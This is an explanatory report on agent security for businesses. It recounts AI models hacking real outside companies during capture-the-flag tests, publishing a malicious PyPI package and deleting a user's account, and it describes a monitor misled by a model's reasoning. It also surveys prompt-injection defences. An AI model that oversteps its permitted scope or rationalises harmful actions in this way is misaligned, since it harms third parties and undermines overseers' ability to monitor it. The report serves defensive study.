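The study varied only the deployer's part of the system prompt, because the providers' own text was inaccessible. It is therefore indirect evidence about messages like the one in GPT-5. It is good evidence that position matters, since the fact itself stayed the same, but it can't show how strongly a provider's hidden message would affect an answer. The models are also old now; Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024. The finding about larger models is a reason to repeat the experiment on current ones before assuming that the problem has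 gone away.

The practical risk comes from features that add personal information automatically. Suppose the wholesaler's platform remembers that one clerk is a union representative and puts this into the system prompt. That clerk and a colleague could then ask the same question and get different answers, and neither would have any reason to compare them. According to Cornelißen, under the October 2026 Model Spec users should never have to wonder whether personalisation made their answer worse, and the model should answer fully and correctly when they ask how it used what it knew about them.

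A model's answer to a question about its instructions is hard to check. Neumann and colleagues found that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service suggested a system prompt for deployers in which the model should decline to discuss its rules because they are "confidential and permanent". A model with instructions like these may refuse to answer or give an incomplete account, and the person asking cannot tell what text the model received. The researchers want auditors to examine system prompts as part of any full assessment of an AI system. A deployer can do some of this alone by moving a fact between its own system prompt and the user's message and comparing the answers, but it cannot run this test on the provider's text.

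## Anthropic's security tests that were connected to the internet

Anthropic was itself wrong about an environment in which it tested its Claude models, whereas OpenAI knew what it had added to GPT-5's input, even though developers could not read it. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they could reach the internet. In four incidents, the earliest in January 2026, the models broke into real systems belonging to outsiders. The fullest account is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, dated 9 September 2026.

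### What Anthropic believed and what was true

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, which measure how well a model can hack. The model receives a fictional scenario and has to obtain a secret, called the flag, from a target machine. Irregular, a company that tests models for several AI developers, built the environment. Anthropic switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure what the models could do. It relied on the environment to keep the models away from real systems.

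Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that some machines in that environment had live internet access and that neither company knew. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies but does not explain what each had assumed. It wrongly told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, and it did not list the systems they were allowed to attack.

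Anthropic held the same mistaken belief in all four incidents, but the consequences differed.

| Model | What was true | Outsiders affected | When Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The internet was reachable, and the command for giving up the task did not work | The owner of one system, and a person whose details the model read | August |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The test machine had direct internet access | A company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | 24 July |
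| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet was reachable from inside the exercise | The owners of 15 systems that installed the model's malicious software, including a security company whose database it entered | 24 July |
| Internal research model | The machines it was supposed to attack had internet access | One unrelated company | 24 July |

In the Opus 4.7 incident, the model attacked the same company in four runs of one exercise. It gained access to several hundred rows of live data, and in the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it also deleted a user's account. Anthropic considered this the most serious impact of the first three incidents.

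Mythos 5 published its malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. PyPI's security systems removed it within an hour. Anthropic believes the 15 systems that installed the package all belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them, which probably limited the damage.

In the other two incidents, the model had lost its target. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model went looking for it. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to give up. A fault in Anthropic's test software prevented this, and the model tried seven more times. Anthropic had wrongly believed that the model in this test could not get out and that it could stop.

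### How the error came to light

Nobody noticed any of the four incidents at the time. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This led Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July. It stopped all its hacking tests that day, found three incidents on 24 July, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it had reached by the end of the month had not detected anything.

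The first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across these in August while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator, and found the Opus 4.6 incident among them. It then searched about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found nothing else as serious. The error went unnoticed for at least six months.

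The first search found six harmful runs, or about one in 23,500. If every run had carried that risk independently, a reviewer who read 1,000 of them would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing a harmful one. Four of the six came from a single exercise, so the real risk was uneven, but the figure suggests why spot checks could fail. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts after the fact. Checking the connections directly would have been much quicker than waiting for a model to misuse them. The check would have had to include the target machines as well as the one where the model started.

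### Anthropic's judgement of the models

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had repeatedly described the internet as part of the simulation. It withdrew that view in September and now writes that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It faults the models for biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively to justify what they are doing) and recklessness (being willing to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm).

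Anthropic is most worried about Mythos 5. Early in its run, the model recognised that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated and never seriously reconsidered. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run separately, and they judged that 79% of the pieces pointed to a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said so about only 1%. Part of the gap may arise because Anthropic asked the copies directly, while nobody had asked the model during the run. But this cannot explain the whole gap, because the model had described 72% of the pieces as part of the simulation.

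Anthropic also restarted the model from points in the recorded run after changing what the model had just seen. When it was about to commit to publishing the package, stronger signs of a real system raised the rate at which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from using the original route, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated alternative. This experiment is better evidence for the charge of recklessness than the model's own explanations, because it measures what the model did.

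Opus 4.7 instead recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed it had agreed to take part. Adding a record that showed a long-established business made almost no difference to how often the model acted against the company. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut that rate from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero.

In July, Anthropic found it encouraging that the research model had stopped when it recognised a real company. But when Anthropic restarted the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts, so the original outcome may have been luck. Anthropic has examined the Opus 4.6 incident less closely and is less concerned about it, largely because the model kept trying to give up.

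Anthropic found no attempt by any of the models to conceal their actions, coordinate with other agents or pursue a goal beyond the assigned exercise. This finding is more certain for what the models did than for what they wrote about it. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when Anthropic presented the question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic's attempts to read the model's internal state also weakly suggested that it was less sure it was in a simulation than it claimed.

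The model's reasoning could mislead an overseer even if the model didn't intend to hide anything. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the written reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed.

All of this is Anthropic's assessment of its own products. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information.

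### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and built a monitor that blocks a model's action, ends the run and alerts a person if the model tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access. It also found that its own sandboxes, like Irregular's environment, differed in places from what their operators intended. Models had made use of these configuration errors, but none of the errors had led to harm outside the sandboxes.

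Before restarting the outside tests, Anthropic asked every organisation that runs its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to adopt new practices. The organisations must confirm before each evaluation that the sandbox is closed, check that the exercise can be solved and monitor the model continuously. They should also have the model try to escape the sandbox under close human supervision before the real test begins.

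Anthropic now wants boundaries written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the connection is open by mistake, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as fake. Models don't always follow instructions, though. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to stay within the listed systems, it stopped at once in 90% of trials if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since then.

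Giving a model a working way to quit may also help. When Anthropic restarted the research model with an instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model always did so within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

### The same fault at other companies

Meta and OpenAI were also affected. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026), published by CNN, reports that Meta confirmed a break-in by its Muse Spark model. Irregular called the cause "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. OpenAI reported a similar incident in Irregular's environment, separate from the Hugging Face break-in.

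Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during a test by Irregular in May (Reuters, *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*, The Straits Times, 2026). Heather Adkins, Google's head of security engineering, said the model stopped each time it realised it had reached a real company.

Irregular says it has fixed the known problems. In Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, it also announces a white paper on running such tests securely.

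Four developers had relied on the same supplier. If a deployer had asked each of them whether Irregular's environment was sealed, four matching answers would have been little better evidence than one, though they would have looked like strong confirmation. The developers would all have been repeating the same mistaken assumption.

### Undisclosed and unknown behaviour

Irregular notified the developers in late July, so for about two months after the May test, Google apparently did not know what Gemini had done. Over the next several weeks, Google made sure that the three companies knew about the break-in but judged that it did not need to tell the public, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). The break-in became public on 18 September, when The Wall Street Journal reported it.

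A disclosure rule could have shortened the second stage but not the first. If a regulator had required Anthropic to describe its test environments in June 2026, Anthropic would have written that the models had no internet access, as it had already told the models. That description would have been honest but inaccurate, and it would have misled anyone who relied on it. By contrast, AWS left its inaccurate description of its sandbox in place after reproducing the gap, so a duty to correct the record would have helped there.

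When a platform's behaviour is unknown, someone needs to check it. Anthropic lists checks that either company could have made, including testing every path to the internet beforehand, watching the logs during the tests and reading the transcripts more thoroughly afterwards. A description of the environment would also have been more useful if it had stated when somebody last checked the connection and from which machines. In June, even a statement that nobody had checked would have been true and useful.

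Anthropic was in much the same position as a deployer, since it ran its models in an environment that another company had built. It had more expertise than almost any customer and worked closely with the supplier, yet it did not find out for months that the environment was connected to the internet. Its own systems were out of reach even with the connection open, because the tests ran on separate infrastructure without access to customer data or sensitive internal systems. This separation did not protect outsiders, who had no part in the tests and no chance to ask about them.

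### How the tests differ from customer deployments

Anthropic had told these models to break into something, removed their usual safeguards and let them work for 10 to 34 hours at a time. A business that uses an agent for invoices does none of this, and Anthropic thinks agents are unlikely to act as these models did in ordinary use. It found that the hacking filters on its released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A separate safeguard in Claude Code, which checks proposed actions before they run, would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's.

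Anthropic also found recklessness outside hacking exercises when it gave its models simulated software and data tasks that they could not finish without probing or breaking out of a sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, compared with 15% for the newer Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1. These rates depend heavily on how Anthropic designed the simulations, so they are poor predictions for any particular business. They do suggest that the choice of model matters when a task becomes impossible.

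Customer deployments are more likely to repeat the operators' mistake than the models' conduct. A platform can accidentally leave a connection open whatever its agents are for, and the error may be harder to discover when an agent doesn't test its limits. The wholesaler's invoice agent has no reason to look for a way out of its sandbox. If the platform's operator were wrong about the agent's network access, the first sign might be a malicious attachment that sent the invoices to a stranger.

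## Rules for limiting harm without trusting the platform

A platform's operator can be wrong about where the platform's connections lead, so a deployer may want limits that hold even when the operator is wrong. Security specialists have published several rules for setting them, some decades older than AI agents. The rules share an argument about what an agent can reach.

### The argument from reach

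1. An agent cannot damage what it cannot reach.
2. Something outside the platform enforces some of the limits on what the agent can reach.
3. Those limits therefore hold whatever the platform does.

An agent can damage only what it can reach, directly or indirectly. The wholesaler's invoice agent can write totals but cannot make payments. If it writes $9,000 instead of $900 and a clerk pays the invoice, the wholesaler still loses money. Other programs and agents may also act on what the agent writes. An agent's reach also includes credentials that nobody meant to give it, such as the Railway token that PocketOS's agent found in an unrelated file.

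Systems outside the platform can enforce limits on an agent even if nobody knows how the platform works. If the wholesaler's database lets the agent's credential change only the invoice total field, it will refuse any other change requested with that credential, whether the request comes from a confused agent, an attacker or a fault in the platform. But the limit works only if every route to the data passes through that check, and an agent that also holds an administrator's login could widen its own access. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges.

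Whatever enforces the limits also has to be separate from the platform. A company that rents its agent platform and its database from the same provider has only that provider's assurances about the controls on both, even though one control may still hold when another fails, as role permissions did when Amazon's sandbox let data out.

A deployer that moves a limit outside the platform then has to know the rules of whoever enforces it. Railway enforced its token rules as written, but PocketOS had misunderstood them and lost its database as a result. A deployer can be more certain of a permission it sets in its own database than of what a token allows when another company defines it.

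The conclusion therefore holds for harm that must pass through the enforcer, if the deployer has understood the enforcer's rules. It does not cover data the deployer has already given the platform, because no outside check separates that data from whatever the platform is connected to. A claim that depends on several limits is also only as well supported as the least certain of them.

### An illustration: a prepaid card and 1,000 customer records

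In a hypothetical example, a deployer asks an agent to organise a mailing and gives it a $200 prepaid card to buy postage and a copy of 1,000 customer records for the addresses. An attacker then gains complete control of the agent.

| Possible harm | Limit | Who sets or enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases on the card | $200 | The card issuer |
| Number of customers whose records leak | 1,000 | The deployer, by choosing what to copy |
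| Records leaving the platform | Whatever the platform's network controls allow | The platform |
| Spread of the records after they leave | None | Nobody |

The card issuer declines any purchase that exceeds the remaining balance. Even if the platform is badly built and the attacker tries a thousand purchases, the approved ones can't total more than $200.

To rely on that figure, the deployer has to know whether the issuer charges fees on top of it, whether a purchase can take the balance below zero and whether the card tops itself up from a bank account. If the card refills to $200 each time it runs out, the most the attacker can spend after n refills is $200 × (n + 1), which has no limit unless n is capped. The card's balance also doesn't limit purchases made another way. If the agent orders goods on account, the seller will invoice the deployer.

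The agent has only a copy of the records, so it can leak no more than the copy contains, unless it can also reach the full customer database. The platform's network controls determine whether any records can leave, and the deployer may know those controls only from a description.

Once the records have left, the first recipient can pass them to any number of others, and nobody can recall them all. The deployer can truthfully say that the attacker could spend at most $200 on the card and expose at most 1,000 customers' records, but it cannot put a limit on the harm to those customers. It can reduce that harm beforehand, without any information about the platform, by copying fewer records or leaving out fields that the mailing doesn't need, such as dates of birth.

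### Least privilege and fail-safe defaults

By 1975, computer scientists had set out the principle of least privilege, under which each program and user has only the access its job requires. This limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks. It also makes misuse easier to investigate, because fewer programs could have been responsible.

Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule specifically permits it. This makes mistakes easier to catch. If the wholesaler forgets to permit something its agent needs, the agent fails and somebody notices. If the wholesaler instead lists what the agent must not do and forgets an item, everything appears to work until the agent or an attacker uses the gap.

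The Australian Signals Directorate applies both principles to agents. It recommends that credentials expire when a job is complete, and that extra access granted for part of a task end as soon as that part is finished. It also uses "fail-safe" in another sense, to describe agents that stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. This is a weaker protection than a database that refuses access by default, because the system must first detect that a case is uncertain.

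Least privilege can limit many kinds of harm, including theft, deletion and unwanted payments, but an agent can still cause harm with the permissions it has. For example, an agent that removes duplicate customer records needs permission to delete records, and it could delete the wrong ones.

When the service that holds the data checks the agent's credential, the deployer does not have to rely on the platform for that check. The deployer must still trust the platform to keep the credential secret, although anyone who stole it would gain only the access it permits. The deployer relies most on the platform's description when judging built-in abilities, such as running code. The deployer did not grant the access that comes with these abilities, so it may be unable to limit that access.

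### The confused deputy

Least privilege concerns how much access a program has. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes what happened when a program used its access on behalf of someone who had less. The events took place about 11 years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

1. Tymshare wanted its compiler, a program that translates code, to record statistics in a system folder. It gave the compiler permission to write files in that folder.
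2. Customers who used the compiler could name a file to receive extra output.
3. Tymshare kept its billing file in the same system folder, and a customer gave that file's name for the output.
4. The operating system saw that the compiler had permission to write there and allowed it. The compiler overwrote the billing information, which was lost.

Hardy points out that the code for writing output was correct until Tymshare added the new permission. The compiler had authority from both the company and the customer, but no way to state which authority it was using. Tymshare let programs choose between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two.

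Hardy preferred capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and permit its use. With these, a customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a customer without one for the billing file could not have made the compiler overwrite it.

The Australian Signals Directorate describes a scenario in which an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs record these as actions by a trusted agent, so the attack takes longer to detect.

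Capabilities would probably help less here than they would have at Tymshare. The compiler was ordinary code, so it would have used the customer's capability for the customer's output every time. But a model that holds two credentials might use the wrong one because of something it has read. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls language models "inherently confusable". He explains that a model predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it, with no built-in separation between instructions and data.

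David C concludes that organisations should plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and should limit those tools with software that contains no language model. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model at all. This approach fits the idea of bounded harm.

The article also cites a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An agent that had read a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger was allowed to do. This would limit theft, deletion and unauthorised payments, provided that the stranger lacked the access needed for them.

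Applying the rule requires software that tracks whose text the model has read and withdraws permissions in time. On a rented platform, that software usually belongs to the platform. If the platform adds a web page or an old message to the model's input without recording where it came from, the agent will keep privileges it should have lost. The deployer can reduce this dependence by never giving the agent the stronger credential.

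### The lethal trifecta

A deployer can also look at which abilities an agent combines. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against combining three:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control;
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out.

A prompt injection can make an agent with all three collect private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft.

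Willison listed 17 products in which researchers had reported such weaknesses since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The list is good evidence that companies often build the dangerous combination, but it does not measure how often criminals exploit it. The vendors had promptly fixed almost all the weaknesses, usually by blocking the route through which stolen data could leave. They cannot do this for customers who combine tools from several suppliers, because no single vendor controls the combined system.

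Willison also distrusted products that try to detect hostile text, because catching 95% of attacks is "very much a failing grade" in web security. A later study, which he described in *New prompt injection papers* (simonw, 2025), supported this view. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against attackers who could keep adjusting their attempts. Attack success rates for most of the defences were originally reported as near zero, but these attackers got past most of them more than 90% of the time. In a competition with 500 participants and a $20,000 prize fund, people defeated all 12. The study dates from October 2025, so newer defences may do better, but the gap between the original and new results is a reason to distrust any defence that has been tested only against fixed attacks.

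A deployer can remove some of the three abilities more reliably than others. It can largely control access to private data by declining to upload a file or connect a database. It can keep out some untrusted content by not connecting the agent to an inbox, but the platform may still add web pages or stored memories. External communication is the hardest to rule out. Willison calls the possible routes "almost limitless", because even loading an image or showing the user a link can carry information out. The deployer may have only the platform's word that a network is closed, as Amazon's customers did.

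### Meta's Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only the theft of data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) addresses a wider range of harm. It allows an agent no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

If a task requires all three in one session, the agent should not work autonomously and needs, at a minimum, a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta adapted the idea from Willison's trifecta and from a rule for Chromium, the software behind Google's Chrome browser. The Chromium rule dates from 2019 and tells programmers to combine no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege (Willison, 2025, in *Chromium Docs*).

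Meta applies its rule to an email assistant that could be tricked by a spam message into forwarding the user's inbox. The designer can remove any one of the properties:

- To remove A, the assistant reads only messages from trusted senders, such as close friends.
- To remove B, it works in a test environment without sensitive data.
- To remove C, it sends email only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

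An agent may also change its combination during a session. It could start by browsing the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems. Because it disconnects first, the agent cannot send anything out, even if it is still following instructions from a hostile web page when it opens those systems.

Meta writes that following the framework reduces the severity of security risks "deterministically". That is fair when fixed software blocks an action, but less so for some of Meta's own examples, because a trusted friend can forward a hostile message and a person can approve a bad draft.

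The rule improves on the trifecta mainly because property C includes changing things as well as sending data out. simonw welcomed this but later noted that Meta's diagram marks the combination of A and C as "safe", although an agent with those two properties can do harm without any private data. For example, a stranger's message could cause the agent to post abuse on a company's public page. Meta is more cautious in its text, where it promises only to avoid the "highest impact consequences" of prompt injection.

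Meta also states that the rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it supplements least privilege rather than replacing it. Nobody has reported that hostile text played a part in the PocketOS deletion, so the agent may have had only properties B and C, which the rule allows.

Several steps depend on the platform. Meta defines a new session as one with a fresh context window, so the model starts without the text from earlier work. A deployer has to know whether the platform really clears that text and whether it carries memories between sessions. A deployer that removes property C also has to know that the agent's outside connections are closed. As with the trifecta, removing property B by withholding data and credentials requires the least trust in the platform.

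### Advice from national cyber security agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner government agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The agencies recommend starting with little access and autonomy and expanding both gradually. They also say that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

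The UK's NCSC advised in May 2026 that an agent is "not ready for deployment" if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

The NCSC published interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models took actions nobody had authorised. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that organisations should not rely solely on safeguards built into a model or agent framework. For riskier uses, the NCSC recommends a robust sandbox and a network that blocks every connection the organisation has not allowed. It warns that agents may find weaknesses in these controls too. It also tells organisations to count every key, access grant and logged-in session when estimating how much damage an agent could do. Formal guidance will eventually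 replace this advice.

A deployer that runs agents on its own servers can apply the network advice itself, but a customer of a hosted platform can only choose among the settings on offer. The customer's monitoring also depends on the records the platform keeps and shares. The NCSC also wants organisations to be able to halt an agent immediately. A customer can cancel the agent's credentials at its own database without the platform's help, but it needs the platform to stop the agent's code and cut its other connections.

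The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes securing agents as "a shared responsibility" in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). The brief notes that choices about an agent's memory, tools and delegation to other agents can contain or amplify a problem. On a hosted platform, the operator makes many of those choices.

*US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes ten voluntary practices for when controls fail, from NIST and two security agencies, CISA and the NSA. They cover preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents with rogue agents. These practices can shorten an incident, but they do not set a limit on its damage in advance.

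The agencies base their advice more on experience and reasoning than on measured results. The Australian Signals Directorate illustrates its guidance with hypothetical scenarios and warns that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate the security of agents reliably. That uncertainty is a good reason to prefer limits that do not depend on how the agent behaves, but it also means nobody can yet show how much each recommendation reduces losses.

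### Objections and replies

A common complaint is that these rules remove what makes agents useful. An email assistant is valuable because it can read messages from strangers, consult private files and reply, which gives it all three of the properties in Meta's rule. Under the even stricter rule about dropping privileges, the wholesaler's agent could no longer update the accounts after reading a supplier's email, because suppliers have no access to them. Meta acknowledges that some popular uses will not fit its rule, such as background tasks in which stopping for approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

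Some restrictions make an agent less useful than others do. Limiting the wholesaler's agent to the invoice total field removes nothing it needs, while requiring approval for every update would eliminate most of the time it saves. Where the useful part of a task is also the dangerous part, the Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to consider other solutions, including dropping the task if it has little value. A business may reasonably decide to accept the risk instead, but it should not then describe the harm as bounded.

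Small harms can also add up across sessions and agents. If 30 agents each have a $200 card, they can spend $6,000 between them, or $72,000 a year if the deployer refills the cards every month. The remedy for spending is a limit on the total, enforced by someone who can see every purchase. The card issuer could do this if all 30 cards drew on one account with a fixed balance.

Untrusted text is harder to track. Suppose one agent reads strangers' emails and writes summaries to a shared file, but has no access to private data. A second agent reads the file, looks up customers and sends them messages. Each seems to have only two of Meta's properties, yet a hostile email could pass through the first agent and cause the second to leak customer data. The rule does cover this case if applied strictly, because the summaries are still untrustworthy, which gives the second agent all three properties.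 But the deployer would have to trace where the text came from. Memory creates the same problem within a single agent. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns that an attacker can plant text that an agent stores, influencing its later sessions. A deployer that cannot inspect the platform's memory may not know that a new session began with an attacker's text.

People may approve an agent's requests without reading them, and Meta lists a user "blindly confirming" a warning among the ways its rule can fail. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends approval for actions where mistakes are serious, such as resetting a system, opening an outside connection or deleting critical records. Asking less often should leave people more time for each decision. It also matters who writes the request. An agent's summary of a payment may be wrong, whereas a bank's own confirmation screen can show the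 payee and amount that the bank will use. Even careful approval only makes harm less likely, because a person can still be deceived, so a deployer cannot claim that approval alone limits how much harm an agent can do.

Finally, a rule against data theft may not prevent other damage. The confused deputy at Tymshare destroyed billing information without revealing any of it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a more recent case in which a booking agent removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. An agent that passes Willison's test because it has no way to send data out can still delete anything it has permission to delete.

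Willison presented the trifecta as a rule about theft, which is a reason to use it only for that purpose. Least privilege covers deletion, because a credential without permission to delete cannot be used to delete anything if the service enforces that limit. Where the agent's job requires that permission, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends that a human approve deletions and that they be reversible. A backup that the agent cannot reach makes many deletions reversible, but it would not have restored the other customer's place on the waiting list if someone else had already taken it.

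## What tests, certificates and documentation can show

A deployer can cap an agent's spending or limit what its credential allows without the platform's help. But to find out whether an invoice can leave the code environment that processes it, the deployer has to rely on its own tests, the provider's documentation or an auditor's report.

### What a failed connection proves

An outside test can prove that a sandbox leaks, but not that it is sealed. If code in the sandbox sends a message to a server that the tester controls, and the message arrives, then data can leave. If nothing arrives, the tester has learned only that this route was closed at that time and in that configuration. To prove that no data can leave, the tester would have to rule out every route, including those they have not thought of. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about software in *Notes on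 Structured Programming* (1970), where he wrote that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that a program has none.

Failures are also harder to interpret. The agent in the AWS forum expert's trial blamed a missing internet connection, but a wrong address or a server that was down can look much the same from inside a sandbox. A tester can rule out these causes by running the same code somewhere with a working connection. Reported successes need checking against the receiving server's log, because an agent may report sending a message that it never sent.

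Repeating a test helps only with intermittent faults. If a fault opens the sandbox in a random 1% of sessions, the chance of 300 clean sessions in a row is 0.99^300, or about 5%. But the gap in Amazon's AgentCore sandbox was always open to one type of traffic, so someone who tested only ordinary web connections could have run 3,000 sessions without finding it.

### The AI Sandboxes framework

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, Fujitsu Research of Europe, June 2026) proposes a way to decide how much a test result can support. Most of the paper concerns robots, cars and industrial plants, but one of its four worked examples is about agents that use tools.

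They use "sandbox" for the whole experiment around a system, not just the barrier around its code. Their sandbox is a controlled environment for testing an AI system at limited risk, with ways to isolate it, monitor it, intervene and keep evidence. They write it as

S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R).

A test of the wholesaler's invoice agent might fill in the eight parts like this:

| Part | Meaning | In a test of the invoice agent |
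|---|---|---|
| U | The system under test | The agent, with its model, instructions and tools |
| E | The model of its surroundings | A copy of the accounts database and a test inbox |
| B | The boundary | Network rules and the scope of a test credential |
| C | What the tester can vary | Suppliers' emails and spreadsheets, some of them hostile |
| M | Monitoring | Records of tool calls and network traffic |
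| I | Means of intervening | A way to stop the agent and cancel its credential |
| A | The evidence kept | Saved records, settings and version numbers |
| R | The risk that remains | Routes and file types that nobody tried |

On a rented platform, the wholesaler could supply E and C itself, but the platform controls the network rules in B and may not share the traffic records in M. The wholesaler would then have to include a good deal in R.

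Singh and colleagues rate the evidence on fifteen dimensions. Six concern how closely the test resembles real use: sensing and world fidelity, timing fidelity, network realism, realism of the machinery, integration with production hardware and software, and evidence that results transfer from simulation to reality. Four concern what the tester can do and see: controllability, observability, attack and fault injection, and scalability. The remaining five are containment, reproducibility, scenario portability, openness to audit, and governance records.

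Each dimension gets a grade for a particular claim. "Strong" requires documented measurements that others can review and, for containment, a tested boundary. "Moderate" means a capability is documented and plausible but not fully validated. "Weak" means the evidence is partial or indirect, and "absent" means there is none. If the public evidence is too thin to judge, as when a provider publishes nothing about its sandbox, the grade is "unclear", which reviewers treat as "absent" when deciding what to claim.

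The reviewer then lists the dimensions that the claim needs, meaning those whose failure would invalidate the argument. If D is a claim about deployment, Rel(D) is that list and e(d) is the grade for dimension d, the most that the evidence can support is

L(D) = min e(d), over every d in Rel(D).

Better evidence on any other dimension makes no difference until the weakest one improves.

### The rule applied to a tool-using agent

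In the example, an agent does well in two research environments. WebArena provides working copies of websites, and ToolSandbox provides simulated tools that remember what the agent has done. Someone concludes from these results that the agent is safe to use with real accounts. Singh and colleagues assess that claim as follows.

1. The tests use fixed versions of the tasks and keep a complete record of the agent's actions. Observability and reproducibility can therefore be strong.
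2. On real accounts, something has to limit what the agent may do. The tests contain no evidence that permission checks would do so, so containment is absent.
3. If the tests left out prompt injection and actions that nobody can reverse, the evidence on attacks and on real consequences is weak.
4. Physical effects don't matter for a claim about software, so the reviewer leaves those dimensions out.
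5. The lowest grade among the necessary dimensions is "absent", so the tests do not support the claim.
6. They can support a narrower one, that the agent completes these tasks with the tools and permissions it had in the test.

Running ten times as many tasks would not change the result. The deployer would need to test the permission checks on the real accounts, which is different from measuring how well the agent does its job.

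The rule can also make a claim easier to support. Singh and colleagues discuss machines with a separate safety device that overrides the AI controller. If the safety argument doesn't depend on the controller's perception, the reviewer can assess the device and leave out the evidence about perception. Similarly, a deployer that relies on a refund cap needs evidence about the cap but not about the model's judgement.

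### What the framework has not shown

The paper reports no new experiments. Singh and colleagues assigned the grades themselves and specified the test configurations for the four examples. The paper therefore does not show whether two reviewers would give the same platform the same grade, or whether companies that used the rule would have fewer incidents.

The result depends heavily on which dimensions a reviewer considers necessary. In the example above, a reviewer who forgot containment would have reached a much more favourable result. Singh and colleagues say that nobody may remove a dimension because its grade is inconvenient. They rely on industry standards to settle the list where these exist. Otherwise, the reviewer has to justify the choice from an analysis of the possible threats.

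The lowest grade is an upper limit on the support for a claim, and the real support may be lower. If a claim needs three independent conditions and each has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all three hold is 0.9³, or about 73%. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their rule does not give a probability of safety and that several strong grades together may not be enough.

A false description can also receive a moderate grade. A reviewer could reasonably have given that grade to AWS's original promise of "complete isolation" for its AgentCore sandbox, which was documented and seemed plausible before anyone tested it.

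### Confidential emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot

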